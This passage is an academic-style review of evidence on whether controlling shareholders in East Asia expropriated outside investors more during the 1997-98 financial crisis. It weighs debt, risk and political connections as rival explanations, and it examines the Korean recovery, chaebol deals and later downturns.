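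Debt is the most important rival explanation. Tan, in *Financial distress and firm performance*, found that firms with little debt outperformed heavily indebted ones among 277 firms in eight East Asian economies, and that the crisis widened the difference. Part of the reason is that lenders have to be paid in full before shareholders get anything. Among the Thai firms in Hanazaki and Liu's sample, debt averaged 28.7 percent of assets in the least indebted fifth and 83.6 percent in the most indebted fifth. A 10 percent fall in the value of assets would wipe out 14 percent of shareholders' equity in the average low-debt firm and 61 percent in the average high-debt one.

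Badly governed firms borrowed more. *Propping and Tunnelling* relates debt to governance measures modelled on Mitton's in a sample of Asian firms that includes Japan, and the estimates are similar without Japan. The table below combines these differences in debt, and the earlier one for pyramids, with Friedman and colleagues' estimate that each extra percentage point of debt was associated with a crisis return 0.46 points lower.

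| Trait | Difference in debt ratio, percentage points | Implied difference in return, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| American listing | −8.0 | +3.7 |
| Big Six auditor | −3.4 | +1.6 |
| More than one line of business | +2.5 | −1.2 |
| Largest shareholder owns 10 points more | −1.4 | +0.6 |
| Part of a pyramid | +2.0 | −0.9 |

Ranking firms by debt would therefore give much the same order as ranking them by Mitton's measures of disclosure and diversification, even if insiders took nothing. But the extra debt of pyramid firms implies returns only about 1 percentage point lower, while Lemmon and Lins found returns 10 to 20 points lower for firms whose insiders had more control than ownership. Unless those firms borrowed far more than pyramid firms in general, the total amount of debt cannot explain much of Lemmon and Lins's result.

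The currency of the debt could matter much more. The baht price of a dollar rose 60 percent. If the average Thai firm in Hanazaki and Liu's sample earned only baht and had not insured against a devaluation, that rise would have cost its shareholders about 8 percent of their equity for every 10 percent of its debt that was in dollars. If the dollar share of debt was 13 to 25 percentage points higher at firms with separated control than at other firms, that would have been enough to produce the whole shortfall of 10 to 20 points. Peng and Jiang's control for debt does not account for this, because it counts a dollar loan and a baht loan of the same size equally.

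The best evidence against the debt explanation is Lemmon and Lins's finding, in the 2001 draft, that Tobin's Q fell 12 percent more in the firms where minority shareholders were most at risk. Tobin's Q compares the market value of the whole firm, including its debt, with the value of its assets. Suppose two firms are each worth 100, one with debts of 20 and the other with debts of 60, and both lose 20. Shareholders lose 25 percent in the first and 50 percent in the second, but Q, which usually counts debt at face value, falls by 20 percent in both. Dollar debt also has a limited effect on Q once the accounts include the devaluation, because the increase in recorded debt offsets the shareholders' loss. A steeper fall in Q therefore suggests that the firms themselves lost more value, or that investors expected insiders to take more of it. Heavy debt could still have contributed by leaving firms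 unable to pay suppliers or finance good projects.

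## What the recovery shows about rival explanations

Weakly governed firms lost more of their value than other firms in 1997-98, but a rise in diversion by insiders is only one possible reason. Investors may have only then noticed weaknesses that already existed. Outsiders know little about firms in the relationship-based systems that Rajan and Zingales describe, and they may not have asked about these weaknesses in good years. The weakly governed firms may also have been riskier, so that any slump would have hit them harder. Or investors may have overreacted and sold shares in the firms they trusted least for less than the shares were worth.

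If a firm's shares fell because investors discovered an existing weakness, that weakness would remain when the economy improved, so the shares should rise in the same proportion as others and stay permanently cheaper. If insiders took more only because returns were low, they should take less once returns recover, and the shares that fell furthest should rise furthest. Bae, Baek and colleagues (2012) built a model on this reasoning in *Do controlling shareholders' expropriation incentives imply a link between corporate governance and firm value?* and found both the larger fall and the larger rebound. The rebound by itself is evidence against the discovery of old weaknesses, but it does not distinguish expropriation from risk or overreaction, which also predict it.

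### Plentiful capital in the crisis, scarce capital in the recovery

The one-period model already predicts the rebound. If R rises from 0.8 back to 1.2 in the earlier example, diversion falls back to its old level. Outside shareholders then gain 60.3 percent where diversion is easy (k = 40) and 52.0 percent where it is hard (k = 10).

Bae and colleagues also assume that capital is plentiful in the crisis and scarce in the recovery, which has to mean relative to the firm's good projects. The crisis removes most of those projects, leaving the firm with more money than it can use well. The spare money earns little, so the insider gives up little by taking it. In the recovery, good projects come back faster than the money to fund them, so an insider who takes money gives up his share of the profit it would have earned. He therefore takes less, and outside shareholders gain both from better returns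 and from keeping more of them.

The earlier rule, S = k(1 − αR), can give the size of the effect if R is the return on the last unit of money left in the firm. For example, a firm might have 100 in cash and an insider who owns 30 percent. In the crisis, it has projects for only 60 of that cash, which return 1.2 per unit, and any spare money keeps its value. Before the crisis and in the recovery, it has more projects than money, and each unit invested returns 2.

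| | k = 40, crisis | k = 40, recovery | k = 10, crisis | k = 10, recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on the last unit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Diversion (S) | 28 | 16 | 7 | 4 |
| Outsiders' value | 58.8 | 117.6 | 73.5 | 134.4 |

Outside shareholders in the weakly governed firm lose 50 percent in the crisis and gain 100 percent in the recovery. In the better governed firm, they lose 45 percent and gain 83 percent. With no diversion, they would lose 44 percent and gain 79 percent.

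The assumption does not fit well with what happened to credit. Almeida and Kim (2012) report, in a draft of *Internal Capital Markets in Business Groups*, that the interest rate on three-year Korean corporate bonds rated AA rose from 14.1 to 24.3 percent in December 1997. Korean firms issued fewer than half as many bonds in 1998 as in 1997 and made 30 percent fewer share issues. Independent firms cut annual investment from 10.8 to 2.1 percent of assets, and the deepest cuts were at firms with a high Tobin's Q, a sign that investors thought they had good opportunities. These firms seem to have lacked the money to fund the projects they had.

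If a credit squeeze leaves a firm with only enough money for its best projects, and those still return 2, the insider in the example takes 16 in the crisis as well, so there is no surge. The surge could reappear if money were also scarce outside the firm. An owner whose other company badly needed cash might value a diverted unit at 1.3 instead of 1, and would then take 28. The prediction of Bae and colleagues therefore depends less on how much capital the country had than on how much a unit of money was worth to the insider inside this firm compared with elsewhere.

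### Korean share prices in the fall and the rebound

The main test covers 608 Korean firms. Those with a wide gap between control and cash-flow rights lost 73.5 percent of their share value on average in the crisis, compared with 68.2 percent for the others. In the recovery, the wide-gap firms gained 158.7 percent on average, compared with 123.6 percent for the others. The table shows what an investment of 100 in each group would have been worth at these average returns.

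| | Wide gap | Other firms | Wide-gap firms' shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 100 | 100 | – |
| After the fall | 26.5 | 31.8 | 16.7% |
| After the recovery | 68.6 | 71.1 | 3.6% |

About four-fifths of the shortfall had disappeared by the end of the recovery. This is hard to explain if investors had simply learned the truth about badly governed firms, because both groups should then have gained 123.6 percent, leaving the wide-gap firms at 59.3, still a sixth behind. The discovery of old weaknesses could still explain the remaining 3.6 percent shortfall. It could explain more if those weaknesses shrank, and Korea did tighten its governance rules in these years.

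The percentage gains, 158.7 for the wide-gap firms and 123.6 for the others, exaggerate the difference between the two rebounds, because a share that has fallen further needs a larger percentage gain to recover the same amount. On a scale where each group's original value is 100, the wide-gap firms regained 42.1 points and the others 39.3, a difference of 2.8. If the wide-gap firms had regained only 39.3 points, their gain would still have been 148 percent, which accounts for about 25 of the 35 percentage points between the groups.

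The average percentage gain also rises when losses are uneven. For example, two pairs of firms could each lose 70 percent on average, with both firms in the first pair falling from 100 to 30 and those in the second falling from 100 to 50 and 10. If all four firms then regain 30 points, the average gain is 100 percent for the first pair and 180 percent for the second. A few near-failures among the wide-gap firms could therefore inflate their average gain. The rebound also excludes the looted firms that failed, because they have no recovery to measure.

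The claim that investors permanently marked down the wide-gap firms still fails. But this means that the size of the gain in the recovery is weak evidence of how much insiders had taken or stopped taking.

### Market risk and overreaction

Differences in risk are harder to rule out. If the shares of wide-gap firms moved about 16 percent more than other shares in every small move, up or down, they would lose 73.5 percent when other firms lost 68.2 percent. In the recovery, when other firms gained 123.6 percent, the same sensitivity would produce a gain of 154 percent, close to the 158.7 percent that wide-gap firms gained. So a modest, constant difference in risk could produce almost the whole Korean pattern without any change in what insiders took. This calculation treats each group's average as a single share, but it shows how much the case for expropriation depends on the controls for risk.

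Bae and colleagues control for risk, but beta, the usual measure, itself changes in a crash. In *Momentum Crashes*, Daniel and Moskowitz (2014) ranked American shares from 1927 to 2013 by their returns over the previous year. The worst tenth had an average beta of 1.61 over the whole period, but after large market falls its beta could rise above 3. When the market recovered, the worst tenth rose far more than the best tenth. From March to May 2009 the worst tenth gained 163 percent and the best tenth 8 percent. In July and August 1932 the gains were 232 and 32 percent.

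Part of the reason is that the shares that fall most with the market tend to be riskier, in that they are more sensitive to its moves. Debt may add to this sensitivity, because losses shrink what is left for shareholders after debts. If a firm with debts of 60 falls in value from 100 to 65, the shareholders' stake falls from 40 to 5. A 10 percent rise in the firm's value then more than doubles that stake, whereas before the fall it would have raised it by 25 percent. Daniel and Moskowitz find the debt explanation plausible for shares but not sufficient, because past losers among currencies and commodities behave the same way.

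A beta estimated before July 1997 would therefore understate how strongly the worst-hit Korean firms would respond to the recovery. If most of those firms had a wide gap, a regression using a pre-crisis beta would overstate the effect of governance by including some of the rebound that risk had caused.

Bae and colleagues also control for past returns. This control helps most if it compares firms whose shares had fallen by similar amounts, because it then accounts for the low base, overreaction and some of the change in beta. It also makes their own theory harder to support, because if diversion caused part of the fall, holding the fall constant removes part of the effect they want to measure. Any extra rebound that remains is therefore stronger evidence for it than the raw averages suggest.

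Company profits provide a check on investor overreaction, because panicking shareholders cannot change what a firm earns. Bae and colleagues examined accounting profits, share returns and share price responses to news events, and concluded from their results as a whole that insiders' incentives to expropriate link governance to firm value. Profit data can't rule out risk as an explanation, however, because a firm with high fixed costs earns less in a slump and more in a boom whoever controls it. Some kinds of diversion also don't show up in profits right away. A cheap sale to the owner's private company lowers reported profit at once, but a loan that he will never repay may stay in the accounts as an asset for years. In Hanazaki and Liu's figures, the lower profits of diversified firms mostly persisted until 2000, which looks more like a lasting weakness than a temptation to expropriate that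 passed with the crisis.

A share's return in the few days after a news event is less likely than its return over a year to reflect a change of strategy or a new loan. But riskier shares also react more strongly to news about the whole economy, so the test separates the explanations only if the news changes how much insiders can gain from expropriation and does not move the market as a whole.

Bae and colleagues extended the comparison to 598 firms in other Asian countries and to 302 Latin American firms around the Argentine crisis of 2001. In both regions, shares of weakly governed firms fell further and then rebounded further. Chance and purely Korean causes are unlikely explanations, because the Latin American result comes from another crisis, in countries that Korea's reforms could not have affected. The result is weaker evidence against risk or overreaction, which should also recur from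 one crisis to the next. Daniel and Moskowitz found that stocks with the worst past returns rebounded in Europe, Japan and Britain as well as in the United States.

Bae and colleagues concede that propping, in which insiders put their own money into a firm, also fits the evidence. In the model with debt, an insider whose firm has a future worth saving takes less and may even prop it up. Better prospects could move an owner from looting to propping, and his help would be worth most to the firms through which he could move money most easily. Outside shareholders would see a large fall and a large rebound whether he had stopped taking money or begun to return it. The rebound would still support the claim that insiders respond to incentives, but it would not measure how much they took.

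### Transfers between firms in the same group

Almeida and Kim give a different account of how controlling families used their power during the crisis. They matched chaebol firms with independent Korean firms that had been similar in profitability, debt, cash, investment and Tobin's Q. Chaebol firms cut investment from 10.4 to 7.2 percent of assets, a much smaller cut than the independent firms made. The two groups had behaved alike in normal years and in 1992, a recession year without a financial crisis. The chaebol also did not raise noticeably more outside money during the crisis.

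*Internal Capital Markets in Business Groups* (2015) traces the money to other firms within the groups. Slow-growing affiliates moved cash to fast-growing ones, mostly by buying their shares. Member firms with better opportunities then invested more and earned more than comparable independent firms, and their value fell less. In the paper's 2012 draft, chaebol shares fell 36.7 percent around the start of the Korean crisis, from five days before 18 November 1997 to 32 days after it, while shares of the matched independent firms fell 47.8 percent.

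These transfers may have created value for the group but still cost some outside shareholders money. Those in the slow-growing affiliate had paid for an investment they did not choose, and whether they gained depended on the price their firm paid for its new shares. The family could favour the firm in which it held the larger claim on profits, which would be tunneling even if the money went to a better project. Almeida and Kim's evidence addresses the efficiency of the transfers but not their fairness.

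It also makes the Korean rebound harder to interpret. Firms that had kept investing through 1998 would have been better placed to grow in 1999. If many wide-gap firms belonged to chaebol, part of their larger gain could come from this investment. But transfers within a group should also have softened the fall, and the wide-gap firms fell further. Almeida and Kim see no contradiction with the finding of Baek and colleagues that chaebol firms with concentrated family ownership lost more, since Baek and colleagues also found that chaebol membership in itself went with a smaller loss. Group membership may have protected a firm from the credit squeeze while the family's position within the firm made outsiders more nervous.

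### Malaysian firms and the subsidies they expected

In Malaysia, share prices may have fallen and recovered partly because investors changed their minds about government favours. Johnson and Mitton matched 424 listed firms to a list of political connections from a book that Gomez and Jomo had completed before the crisis. They found 67 connected firms, 53 with ties to the camp of the prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, and 14 with ties mainly to his deputy, Anwar Ibrahim.

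From July 1997 to August 1998, shares of connected firms fell 83.0 percent and those of other firms 77.7 percent. After adjusting for size, debt and industry, Johnson and Mitton estimate that a connection added 7.7 percentage points to a firm's fall, about as much as an increase of 55 percentage points in its debt ratio would have added. This is a small part of the total fall, so connections account for only about 9 percent of the connected firms' estimated $60 billion loss. The rest came from causes that also hurt unconnected firms.

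Lost subsidies could explain the 7.7 points, but so could connected owners diverting more than others when returns fell, since the regression includes no measure of how well each firm protected its shareholders. Johnson and Mitton base their case for lost subsidies mainly on what happened next. On 1 September 1998 the government announced capital controls. The next day it fixed the exchange rate and Mahathir dismissed Anwar, whom the authorities jailed on 20 September. With less fear of capital flight, the government could again support favoured firms, but a tie to Anwar was now worth little.

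| | Mahathir-connected | Anwar-connected | Unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 53 | 14 | 357 |
| July 1997 to August 1998 | −83.4% | −81.3% | −77.7% |
| September 1998 | +61.7% | +31.3% | +37.1% |

Firms connected to Mahathir and firms connected to Anwar had fallen almost equally, but Mahathir's then gained twice as much. A low base, overreaction to the earlier fall, or a difference in risk shared by both groups can't easily explain that gap. With the usual controls, Mahathir's firms gained 19.9 percentage points more than unconnected firms in September. Anwar's gained 6.3 points less than unconnected firms, a difference that was not statistically significant. Mahathir's firms gained $5 billion that month, and Johnson and Mitton attribute about 32 percent of it to the increased value of their connections.

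The market also rose sharply in February 1998, November 1998 and April 1999, but connected firms did not do significantly better than others in any of these months. They did so only when political news gave investors a reason to expect support. If connected firms were simply riskier, they should have gained more in every strong month. The Korean rebound lacks comparable evidence.

Of the 14 firms tied to Anwar, eight had Quek Leng Chan as their main businessman and four had Ishak Ismail, so bad news about these two people could have held back most of the group. Johnson and Mitton report that allowing for shared owners does not change the significance of their results. They also argue that the political ties grew out of school friendships and other personal history, not the nature of the firms. That makes it less likely that Mahathir had allied himself with firms that would have recovered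 faster anyway.

Bad management before the crisis does not explain the connected firms' losses well either. Their average return on assets had been lower, but the difference was not significant once Johnson and Mitton allowed for other characteristics. The ratio of book value to market value was almost the same in both groups, 0.47 and 0.45, so investors had not marked down connected firms for expected expropriation. Johnson and Mitton reject the idea that the fall was a "punishment for past misdeeds". They think the firms had been receiving something valuable and investors feared that it would stop.

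After September 1998 the government did help several of them. In December 2000 it bought back a 29 percent stake in the national airline from Tajudin Ramli, a businessman close to Mahathir's ally Daim Zainuddin, at about twice the market price, according to press reports. Johnson and Mitton rely on press accounts because Malaysia did not usually publish its subsidies, so nobody can check the estimate they drew from share prices against the money that firms received.

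Losing a subsidy is different from losing money to an insider, but the two can be hard to separate in practice. A subsidy makes a firm more profitable, which gives its owner more reason to leave money in it. Withdrawing the subsidy could therefore lead the owner to divert more, and the share price would reflect both losses. A political favour can also be permission to expropriate. In November 1997 United Engineers Malaysia obtained a waiver of stock market rules so that it could bail out its parent company, Renong, whose chairman had good political connections. The stock market dropped sharply on the news. In late 2000 United Engineers agreed to buy $1.8 billion of troubled assets from Renong, and its shareholders protested. The connection worked like a subsidy for Renong's investors, but United Engineers' minority shareholders bore much of the cost.

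## What insiders are recorded as having taken

Even a steep fall in share prices is only indirect evidence that an insider took anything, because prices reflect what investors expect to lose. A deal such as United Engineers' purchase of shares in its parent, Renong, in November 1997 is better evidence, because it has a date, a buyer and a price to compare with the value of the shares. Four well-known studies examine deals of this kind, or the shareholdings behind them, in Korea and Hong Kong. They give good reason to believe that controlling shareholders took value from outsiders, but none shows that insiders took more in 1997-98 than before.

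### What a direct test needs

To measure a rise in expropriation, a researcher needs the same kind of transaction, priced in the same way, before and during the crisis. Sales of new shares by one firm in a group to another would do, because a listed firm's shares have a market price. Suppose such sales took place at 15 percent below the market price before the crisis and 30 percent below it during the crisis. The discount has doubled, but any buyer may demand a larger one when cash is scarce. If the discount on sales to unrelated buyers rose from 10 to 22 percent over the same period, little of the increase is peculiar to the group:

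extra discount in the crisis = (30 − 15) − (22 − 10) = 3 percentage points

The market price is also a poor benchmark in a crash. If a board agrees to sell shares at their current price of 100, and the price drops to 80 before the sale goes through, the buyer pays 25 percent above the market price, although nobody intended a favour. The Korean index fell by 30 percent in five weeks at the end of 1997, so moving the comparison date by a few days could turn a discount into a premium.

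The total that insiders take depends on the number of deals as well as their terms. If 100 sales each transfer 5 from outsiders to insiders, outsiders lose 500. If each sale transfers 7 but there are only 70 sales, they lose 490. Korean firms made 30 percent fewer share issues in 1998 than in 1997, so worse terms for outsiders would not alone prove that insiders took more in total.

### Mergers and private share sales in Korea

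In *Tunneling or Value Added?* (2002), Bae, Kang and Kim studied mergers by Korean firms between 1981 and 1997. When a chaebol firm made an acquisition, its share price fell on average, so its minority shareholders lost money. But its controlling shareholder usually gained because the acquisition raised the value of other firms in the group.

Suppose a family owns 20 percent of the acquiring firm and 40 percent of the group's other firms. If the acquisition lowers the acquirer's value by 10 and raises the combined value of the other firms by 8, the family loses 2 on the first stake and gains 3.2 on the second. Its net gain is 1.2, although the group as a whole is worth 2 less.

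Almost all of these mergers took place before the crisis, so the study has no crisis period to compare them with. It is evidence against the idea that insiders treated shareholders well as long as prospects were good, since the Korean economy was growing fast for most of those years. In a later study of chaebol mergers, Kim, Lee and Park again found lower returns for chaebol acquirers than for others, and asked whether tunneling or selection explains the difference. Selection would mean that chaebol firms that make acquisitions differ from other acquirers in ways that investors dislike, regardless of what the family gains from the deal.

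*Business Groups and Tunneling* (Baek, Kang and Lee, 2006) came closer to a direct test. It examined private sales of shares, and of bonds that give a right to shares, in which the issuer chooses the buyer. The price can favour either side. Suppose a family owns 40 percent of the issuer and 10 percent of the buyer, and the buyer pays 130 for shares worth 100. The family gains 12 through the issuer and loses 3 through the buyer, while the buyer's outside shareholders lose 27. If the family owned more of the buyer than of the issuer, it would prefer a price below 100.

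Chaebol issuers set prices that benefited their controlling shareholders. When they sold securities at a premium to another firm in the group and the family stood to gain overall, the issuer's share price rose 8.8 percent more on the announcement than other issuers' did. The buyer's return was 5.8 percent lower than other buyers'. These figures still come from share prices, but they measure reactions to individual deals whose prices were known. Investors might also take a high price as a sign that the family thinks well of the issuer, but then the buyer's shares should not have done badly.

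The sample runs from 1989 to 2000 and so spans the crisis, but the estimates compare types of firm and deal rather than periods. The 2004 working paper also reports that firms with good past performance tended to sell securities cheaply to other members of their chaebol, and that they lost more than other buyers when they bought from a poorly performing member. A crisis leaves more members performing poorly, so such rescues could become more common even if the family were no keener to enrich itself. The outside shareholders of the stronger firm would then bear more of the cost of supporting the weaker one.

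Even if split by date, the sample would probably be too small to reveal a moderate surge. Suppose announcement returns have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and there are 50 relevant deals before the crisis and 50 during it. To be significant at the usual 5 percent level, the average loss would have to change by about 6 points, which is as much as the buyers' entire shortfall. If the 5.8 percent shortfall rose by about a fifth, as diversion does in the main example of the one-period model, the change would be about 1.1 points, and detecting it would take some 1,400 deals in each period. The lack of a measured rise is therefore weak evidence that no rise took place.

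### Two Samsung share deals

*A Survey of Research on the Corporate Governance of Korean Firms* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2021) reports that transfers of wealth from minority shareholders to the heirs of controlling families are quite common in Korea and, in many cases, legal. Two such deals at Samsung, one before the crisis and one just after its worst months, allow a rough comparison.

In late 1996 Samsung Everland, which ran an amusement park, issued bonds convertible into shares. Nearly all its shareholders, mostly other Samsung companies, declined to buy, and the children of the group's chairman, Lee Kun Hee, bought the bonds instead. In February 1999 Samsung SDS, a computer services company, sold bonds with rights to new shares to Lee's children and two executives. Neither company was listed at the time, so the courts had to estimate what the shares were worth. The figures below come from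 the Seoul High Court's judgments of 2007 and 2009 and from the prosecutors' cases.

| | Everland, 1996 | SDS, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per share, won | 7,700 | 7,150 |
| Court's estimate of value, won | 14,825 | 14,230 |
| Discount on the court's estimate | 48% | 50% |
| Prosecutors' estimate of value, won | 85,000 | 55,000 |
| Discount on the prosecutors' estimate | 91% | 87% |

By either set of estimates, the family paid about the same fraction of the shares' value in both deals. Two deals are too few to settle the question, and Korean prospects were already improving by February 1999. But the Everland bond issue shows that a very large discount did not require a crisis. In 2009 the Supreme Court cleared Everland's executives because existing shareholders had been offered the bonds, though it left in place the principle that a cheap sale directly to outsiders could be a crime.

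The SDS sale came months before Lee gave part of his wealth to pay Samsung Motors' debts. Lee's family took value from one group company and supported another in the same year, so neither transaction alone is enough to tell whether the family was taking more from the group than usual.

### Trade and investment within the chaebol

Insiders can also take value without any unusual share sale. *Ownership structure, expropriation, and performance of group-affiliated companies in Korea* (Chang, 2003) also found strong evidence that controlling shareholders moved profits between affiliates through trade within the group. If a family owns 60 percent of a parts maker and 10 percent of the car maker it supplies, overcharging the car maker by 10 gives the family 6 through the parts maker and costs it 1 through the car maker. The overcharge also makes the parts maker look better run than the car maker,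 even if both are equally efficient.

Chang did not measure whether these transfers grew in the crisis. Low share prices could have made it cheaper for insiders to buy stakes before good news, but they would have gained by timing their purchases well, not by moving money out of the firm. Chang and Shin (2003) looked for transfers in the groups' combined accounts for 1999 and 2000 and found that the pattern of operating cash flows did not fit tunneling. Those years cover only the recovery, so the result could mean that tunneling had declined or that it had never been very visible in operating cash flow.

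*The Very Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (Lee, Park and Shin, 2005) examines how chaebol distributed capital among their firms from 1991 to 2000. Before the crisis, poorly performing firms with few investment opportunities invested more than better performers in the same groups, and stronger firms subsidised weaker ones. This misallocation seems to have disappeared after the crisis, when banks had more power over the groups.

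If these subsidies reflected tunneling, it was worst during the boom. But a family can make bad investments without gaining from them. It may keep a failing steel mill open out of pride or to preserve the size of its group, and lose money on the mill along with the outside shareholders. The finding is better evidence that outside shareholders were already losing money before 1997 than that their losses went to the family.

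### Connected deals in Hong Kong

Cheung, Rau and Stouraitis (2006) studied connected transactions (deals between a listed company and its controlling shareholder) in Hong Kong from 1998 to 2000. Firms that announced such deals earned significantly negative excess returns, meaning their shares did worse than general market movements would predict. They also did significantly worse than firms announcing similar deals with unrelated parties. This comparison is the study's main strength, because investors may dislike some acquisitions or asset sales regardless of who the other party is.

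The sample begins when the crisis was well under way, so it cannot show how connected deals compared with those of 1995 or 1996. It does show that expropriation was not confined to countries with weak law. Hong Kong had almost the highest legal score of the seven economies in Peng and Jiang's study. Its disclosure rules are part of the reason researchers could find these deals, which might never have come to light in a country with weaker disclosure.

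*Tunneling, propping, and expropriation* also bears on studies that infer expropriation from share prices. Cheung and his co-authors found only limited evidence that firms traded at a discount before they announced connected deals. They conclude that investors cannot predict expropriation and mark a firm down only when it happens. The share price may then fall by much more than the deal costs the firm. If a connected deal takes 5 from a firm worth 100 and convinces investors that insiders will take another 10, the price drops by 15.

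If investors are this slow to recognise the danger, a crisis could prompt them to reprice many badly governed firms at once for behaviour that had gone on for years. But Claessens and colleagues found a significant discount in Hong Kong at the end of 1996 for firms whose owners had more votes than cash-flow rights. Investors seem to have known which ownership structures were dangerous, but not which firms' insiders would expropriate next.

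### Banks in Indonesia and Thailand

The largest recorded sums come from failed banks, where the outside investors who lost most were depositors and the state. During the crisis, Indonesia's central bank lent 144.5 trillion rupiah (about $13.6 billion at the September 1998 exchange rate) to 48 commercial banks so they could repay depositors. In 2000 the country's Supreme Audit Agency reported that the state could lose 138.4 trillion of it. The agency found that the banks had misused 84.8 trillion, or 59 percent of the loans, partly by paying companies related to their owners and trading in foreign currency.

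This is the strongest official evidence of large-scale taking during the crisis itself. An owner who expected the government to close his bank had little to gain from keeping money in it, and the falling rupiah made dollars held elsewhere more valuable. In the models, both are reasons to loot. But the lending also put far more money within the owners' reach than before, and they might have done the same with such sums in a good year if the central bank had offered them. The auditors' figure of 84.8 trillion does not measure what owners kept, because it covers every use outside the rules, including currency trades that lost money.

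Some of the money had gone before the crisis began. In November 1997 the Indonesian government closed 16 banks, including Bank Harapan Sentosa. In 2002 a Jakarta court sentenced the bank's owner, Hendra Rahardja, in absentia to life imprisonment and put the state's loss at 1.95 trillion rupiah. Much of the case concerned loans the bank had made to companies in his group between 1992 and 1996. The state bore losses from loans made during the boom because the central bank had supported Bank Harapan Sentosa in 1997.

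Thailand's Bangkok Bank of Commerce collapsed while the economy was still growing. In May 1996, fourteen months before the baht fell, an opposition politician told parliament that the bank had about 78 billion baht of bad loans, roughly $3 billion at the time. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the central bank had to step in. The bank had lent heavily to politicians and to companies linked to Rakesh Saxena, an adviser to its president, often against land worth far less than its stated value. Saxena fled to Canada, which extradited him in 2009 after a thirteen-year legal fight. In 2012 a Bangkok court sentenced him to ten years in prison for embezzlement and ordered him to repay more than 1 billion baht.

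A fall in expected returns cannot explain losses this large during a boom, but the one-period model allows for them, because an adviser who owns little or none of a bank takes about as much from it in good years as in bad. The collapse may have helped cause the later crisis by showing foreign lenders how poorly the authorities supervised Thai banks.

Court cases are a poor guide to how much insiders took in different years. A growing bank can pay old depositors with new deposits and renew bad loans so they appear sound, which hides the theft until new deposits stop coming in. Auditors and prosecutors then examine the banks that failed, not those that survived. Convictions would therefore cluster after a crisis even if insiders had taken the same amount every year.

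### Korean profits before 1997

If insiders had long been taking a great deal, firms under their control should have earned less even in good years. Joh (2003), in *Corporate governance and firm profitability*, tested this on 5,829 audited Korean firms from 1993 to 1997, almost entirely before the won collapsed. After controlling for firm and industry characteristics, she found that firms with less concentrated ownership were less profitable. Publicly traded firms also earned less than private ones, which fits the view that insiders had more to gain when they could take from outside shareholders.

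Korean firms had few internal defences against such behaviour. Kim, Kim and Park note that hardly any had outside directors before 1997, apart from a few banks and state-owned companies. A family that wanted one affiliate to overpay another therefore seldom had to persuade an outside director.

Low profits do not measure how much insiders took. Almeida, Park and colleagues suggest that a family may place its less profitable firms in pyramids, which would make pyramid firms look badly run even if nobody tunneled anything out of them. Chang's finding that performance determines ownership raises a similar possibility. If families buy larger stakes in the firms they expect to do well, the firms in which they hold small stakes will be weaker from the start.

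Joh's comparison of good and bad years avoids part of this problem, because a firm's place in its group changes slowly. The profit shortfall at firms with excess control rights was larger when the economy grew slowly, as would be expected if insiders diverted much more in those years. But a weak firm with heavy debts would also fall further behind in a slow year. The Korean economy also grew in every year of her sample, so her result is evidence only about mild slowdowns, not a collapse like that of 1998.

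The pre-crisis evidence therefore suggests that expropriation was already high and the crisis exposed it, though it may also have risen by a smaller amount during the crisis. The one-period model gives similar proportions. In the example with weak law, the insider diverts 25.6 in the good year and 30.4 in the bad one. An auditor who examined the books only after the crash would find the 30.4 and might blame it all on the crisis, although the insider would have taken 84 percent of that amount in a good year.

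## Later downturns and Korea's governance reform

In the one-period model, an insider takes more when the return R falls and less when the law lowers k, the ease of diversion. Later events changed R and k separately. Returns fell in the Argentine crisis of 2001, which Bae and colleagues included in their comparison, and in most countries at once during the recessions of 2008-09 and 2020. A 1999 Korean law aimed to make diversion harder, but only at large firms.

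### Family firms in the 2008-09 crisis

*Does Family Control Matter?* (Lins, Volpin and Wagner, 2013) compared share returns at more than 8,500 nonfinancial firms in 35 countries outside the United States from mid-August 2008 to mid-March 2009. The median firm lost 41 percent. Families controlled 11 percent of the firms, holding at least a quarter of the votes in each. These firms lost 1.7 percentage points more than firms without a controlling shareholder (1.4 in the paper's introduction), while firms with other large shareholders lost 2.3 points less.

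The shortfall is much smaller than the 10 to 20 points that Lemmon and Lins found in East Asia in 1997-98, and the one-period model can explain it. When R fell by a third in the earlier example, higher diversion added 0.9 points to outsiders' losses under stronger law and 4.3 under weaker law. But the model also predicts a larger shortfall where the law is weaker, and Lins and colleagues found that family firms' shortfall relative to other firms was no larger in countries with weak shareholder protection. This counts against expropriation as the main cause, at least if national law determines how much expropriation costs the insider.

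Differences between firms fit the theory better. Family firms did worse than firms without a controlling shareholder only if they had above-median cash or free cash flow, or if their accounts followed local instead of international standards. Each of these traits gives a family more freedom in using the firm's money.

Lins and colleagues also found that family firms cut capital spending by 0.52 percent of assets more than other firms did, about a seventh of what the median firm spent. Firms that cut more lost more of their value, and the cuts account for roughly a third of the family firms' shortfall. Lins and colleagues argue that families, whose wealth is tied up in their firms, gave up good projects to make sure the firms survived. This may harm outside shareholders, but it is not diversion. In the model with debt, an insider protects his firm this way if its future is worth a lot to him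 and otherwise loots it.

Family firms did not differ from others in cash, debt or dividends, although the money saved should have increased cash or dividends or reduced debt. The money may have covered weaker earnings, or the amount, half a percent of assets, may be too small to detect. It may also have gone to the family's other companies through loans or trade, which the study did not measure.

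The behaviour of family groups gives some support to this last possibility. When one firm in a group did extremely badly, healthier firms in the same group cut investment by 4 to 21 percent more than firms in family groups with no such member. But this estimate depends on only 15 or 29 healthy firms, and it is no longer statistically significant when a looser definition of distress adds more firms. It also cannot show that the money reached the weak firm.

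*Do firms benefit from related party transactions with foreign affiliates?* (2020) provides direct evidence on transfers between Korean firms and their foreign affiliates. It found that high-tech firms used deals with their affiliates in emerging countries to support those that were performing poorly, especially around the 2008 crisis, and found little sign that they drained the affiliates to benefit the parent. This is some evidence against a surge in tunneling, because a controlling family usually has a larger claim on the parent's profits than on the affiliate's and would gain by moving money to the parent. The study does not cover deals with the family's private companies in Korea, where the temptation to tunnel is greater.

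### The 2020 pandemic

In 2020 the result for family firms reversed. *Corporate immunity to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ding, Levine and colleagues, 2021) covers firms in 61 economies and finds that shares of family-controlled firms did better than those of other firms. The advantage was greatest where the family held its shares directly and employed managers from outside the family. Shares also fell less at firms whose executives were easier to remove.

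The benefit of direct ownership fits the common view that investors distrust owners who have more control than cash-flow rights. The one-period model can explain this benefit, like the losses of 1997-98, only if diversion is also easier in pyramids.

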